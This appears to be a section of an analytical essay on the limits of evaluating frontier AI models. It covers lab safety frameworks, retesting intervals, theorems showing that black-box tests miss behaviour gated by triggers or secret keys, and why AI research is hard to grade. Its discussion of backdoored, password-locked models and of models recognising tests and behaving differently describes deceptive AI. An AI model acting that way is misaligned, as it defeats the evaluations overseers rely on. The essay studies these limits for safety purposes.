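An outside reviewer can disagree with such an argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Five days after that review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that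 this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was a forecast and the system card described a single model. The forecast deals with a route that no test of a present model can cover, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a count of failures.

OpenAI's published framework comes closest to the point about budgets. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it regards any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound. It planned frequent tests that it can run at scale, with rarer and more rigorous "deep dives". But a developer setting a safety margin needs to know how far the true ability might exceed the measured level, and it can't learn that from a lower bound or from frequent testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets up research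 categories for risks that it does not yet track formally, partly to develop better elicitation techniques for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra had approached the critical threshold.

Retesting intervals have also become less adequate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, a model gains in about three months what it used to gain in six, so a developer would have to retest about every three months to keep the protection that a six-month interval used to give.

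### Tests that see only a model's answers

More testing lowers the limit on a success rate, but only for inputs like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out what follows if a model behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers. A black-box tester sees the answers and nothing inside the model. Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ the share of real inputs that are triggers, and L the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers on every input that isn't a trigger. After m random test inputs, any method of estimating the real risk will, for at least one of the two models, be wrong on average by at least

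(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The tester learns nothing about whether the model is harmful or harmless until a trigger turns up. Suppose one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, half of inputs in real use are triggers, and every trigger causes the greatest possible harm. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.5. After 100 tests, the average error in estimating it is at least 0.11, and after 3,000 tests this lower limit falls to 0.006. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger, which follows the same 3/p rule that applies to rare successes.

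Srivastava derives a lower limit on the error of a tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers. Triggers are scattered over all possible inputs by a random function, so every choice has the same small chance ε of hitting one. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). With ε at one in 1,000 and m = 100 tests, this is only about 0.0002. The limit is small because the triggers are as rare in use as in testing. An error of this size matters only if a single bad answer in 1,000 is serious, which it may be for a dangerous ability.

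The strongest result depends on a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the unsafe model misbehaves when a certain function of the second part equals the first. Anyone with the key can produce such inputs at will, so every input in real use can be a trigger, but a tester without the key would have to guess. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can then distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance. The proof also assumes that the tester cannot compute the function, since otherwise it could produce triggers immediately.

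These results apply only partly to models that nobody tried to make deceptive. Nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to contain a cryptographic lock, so the result about secret keys concerns deliberate sabotage. Srivastava notes that the proofs concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The proofs require the unsafe model to match the safe one exactly outside the triggers, but real abilities usually leave traces elsewhere, such as the partial successes of Opus 4.6 in the Firefox test. An extension of the theorems does not cover such traces either, because it allows a less sharp difference on the triggers but still assumes identical answers on all other inputs. The theorems also leave out fine-tuning, which recovered most of the hidden skill in password-locked models from a few examples.

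The theorem about random test inputs is the most relevant to ordinary models because it assumes only a difference between testing and use, not deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with few snowy days and then driven by someone in a snowy region. Similarly, testing a model's exploit writing on web servers could miss its skill with industrial control software. A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, which falls between accident and sabotage. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations both evaluation awareness and the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

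Srivastava suggests using a probe inside the model to detect whether a trigger is active. Suppose the probe recognises 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. By Srivastava's formula, estimating the real risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many test inputs. But a tester who had real inputs and could grade the answers could measure the harm directly, and would need only about 740 real inputs for the same accuracy. Most of the advantage in this comparison therefore comes from having real inputs. A probe is more useful when real answers are hard to grade, or when it also works on inputs that nobody has tried.

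Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test can find.

### Tasks that no one can grade

All the tests in the example rely on someone recognising success, because otherwise a tester cannot count successes, award partial credit or run RL. An unreliable grader also limits how low a success rate the tests can detect, however many attempts the model makes. Suppose that reviewers accept 3% of a model's research proposals, and that they accept somewhere between 1% and 3% of worthless ones. The model's true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2%. If they reviewed 10,000 more proposals, the 3% figure would become more precise, but the range would stay as wide, because the uncertainty is about how often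 they accept worthless proposals.

AI research is such a task. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two months later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its evidence included a survey of its staff and examples of the model falling short of its researchers.

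Surveys are a poor substitute for a grader. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express, while benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The figures measure different things, and a researcher can work much faster on some tasks without the whole company speeding up as much. An evaluator with only the survey could not have known how much smaller the overall effect was.

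Testers can reduce the problem by mixing in proposals they know are worthless, which measures how often reviewers are fooled. They can also use research questions with known but unpublished answers, so that the reviewers know the result and the model can't have read it. Both methods work only for problems that people have already solved. On an unsolved problem, reviewers may reject a correct answer because they can't follow it, and the tester would record a failure.
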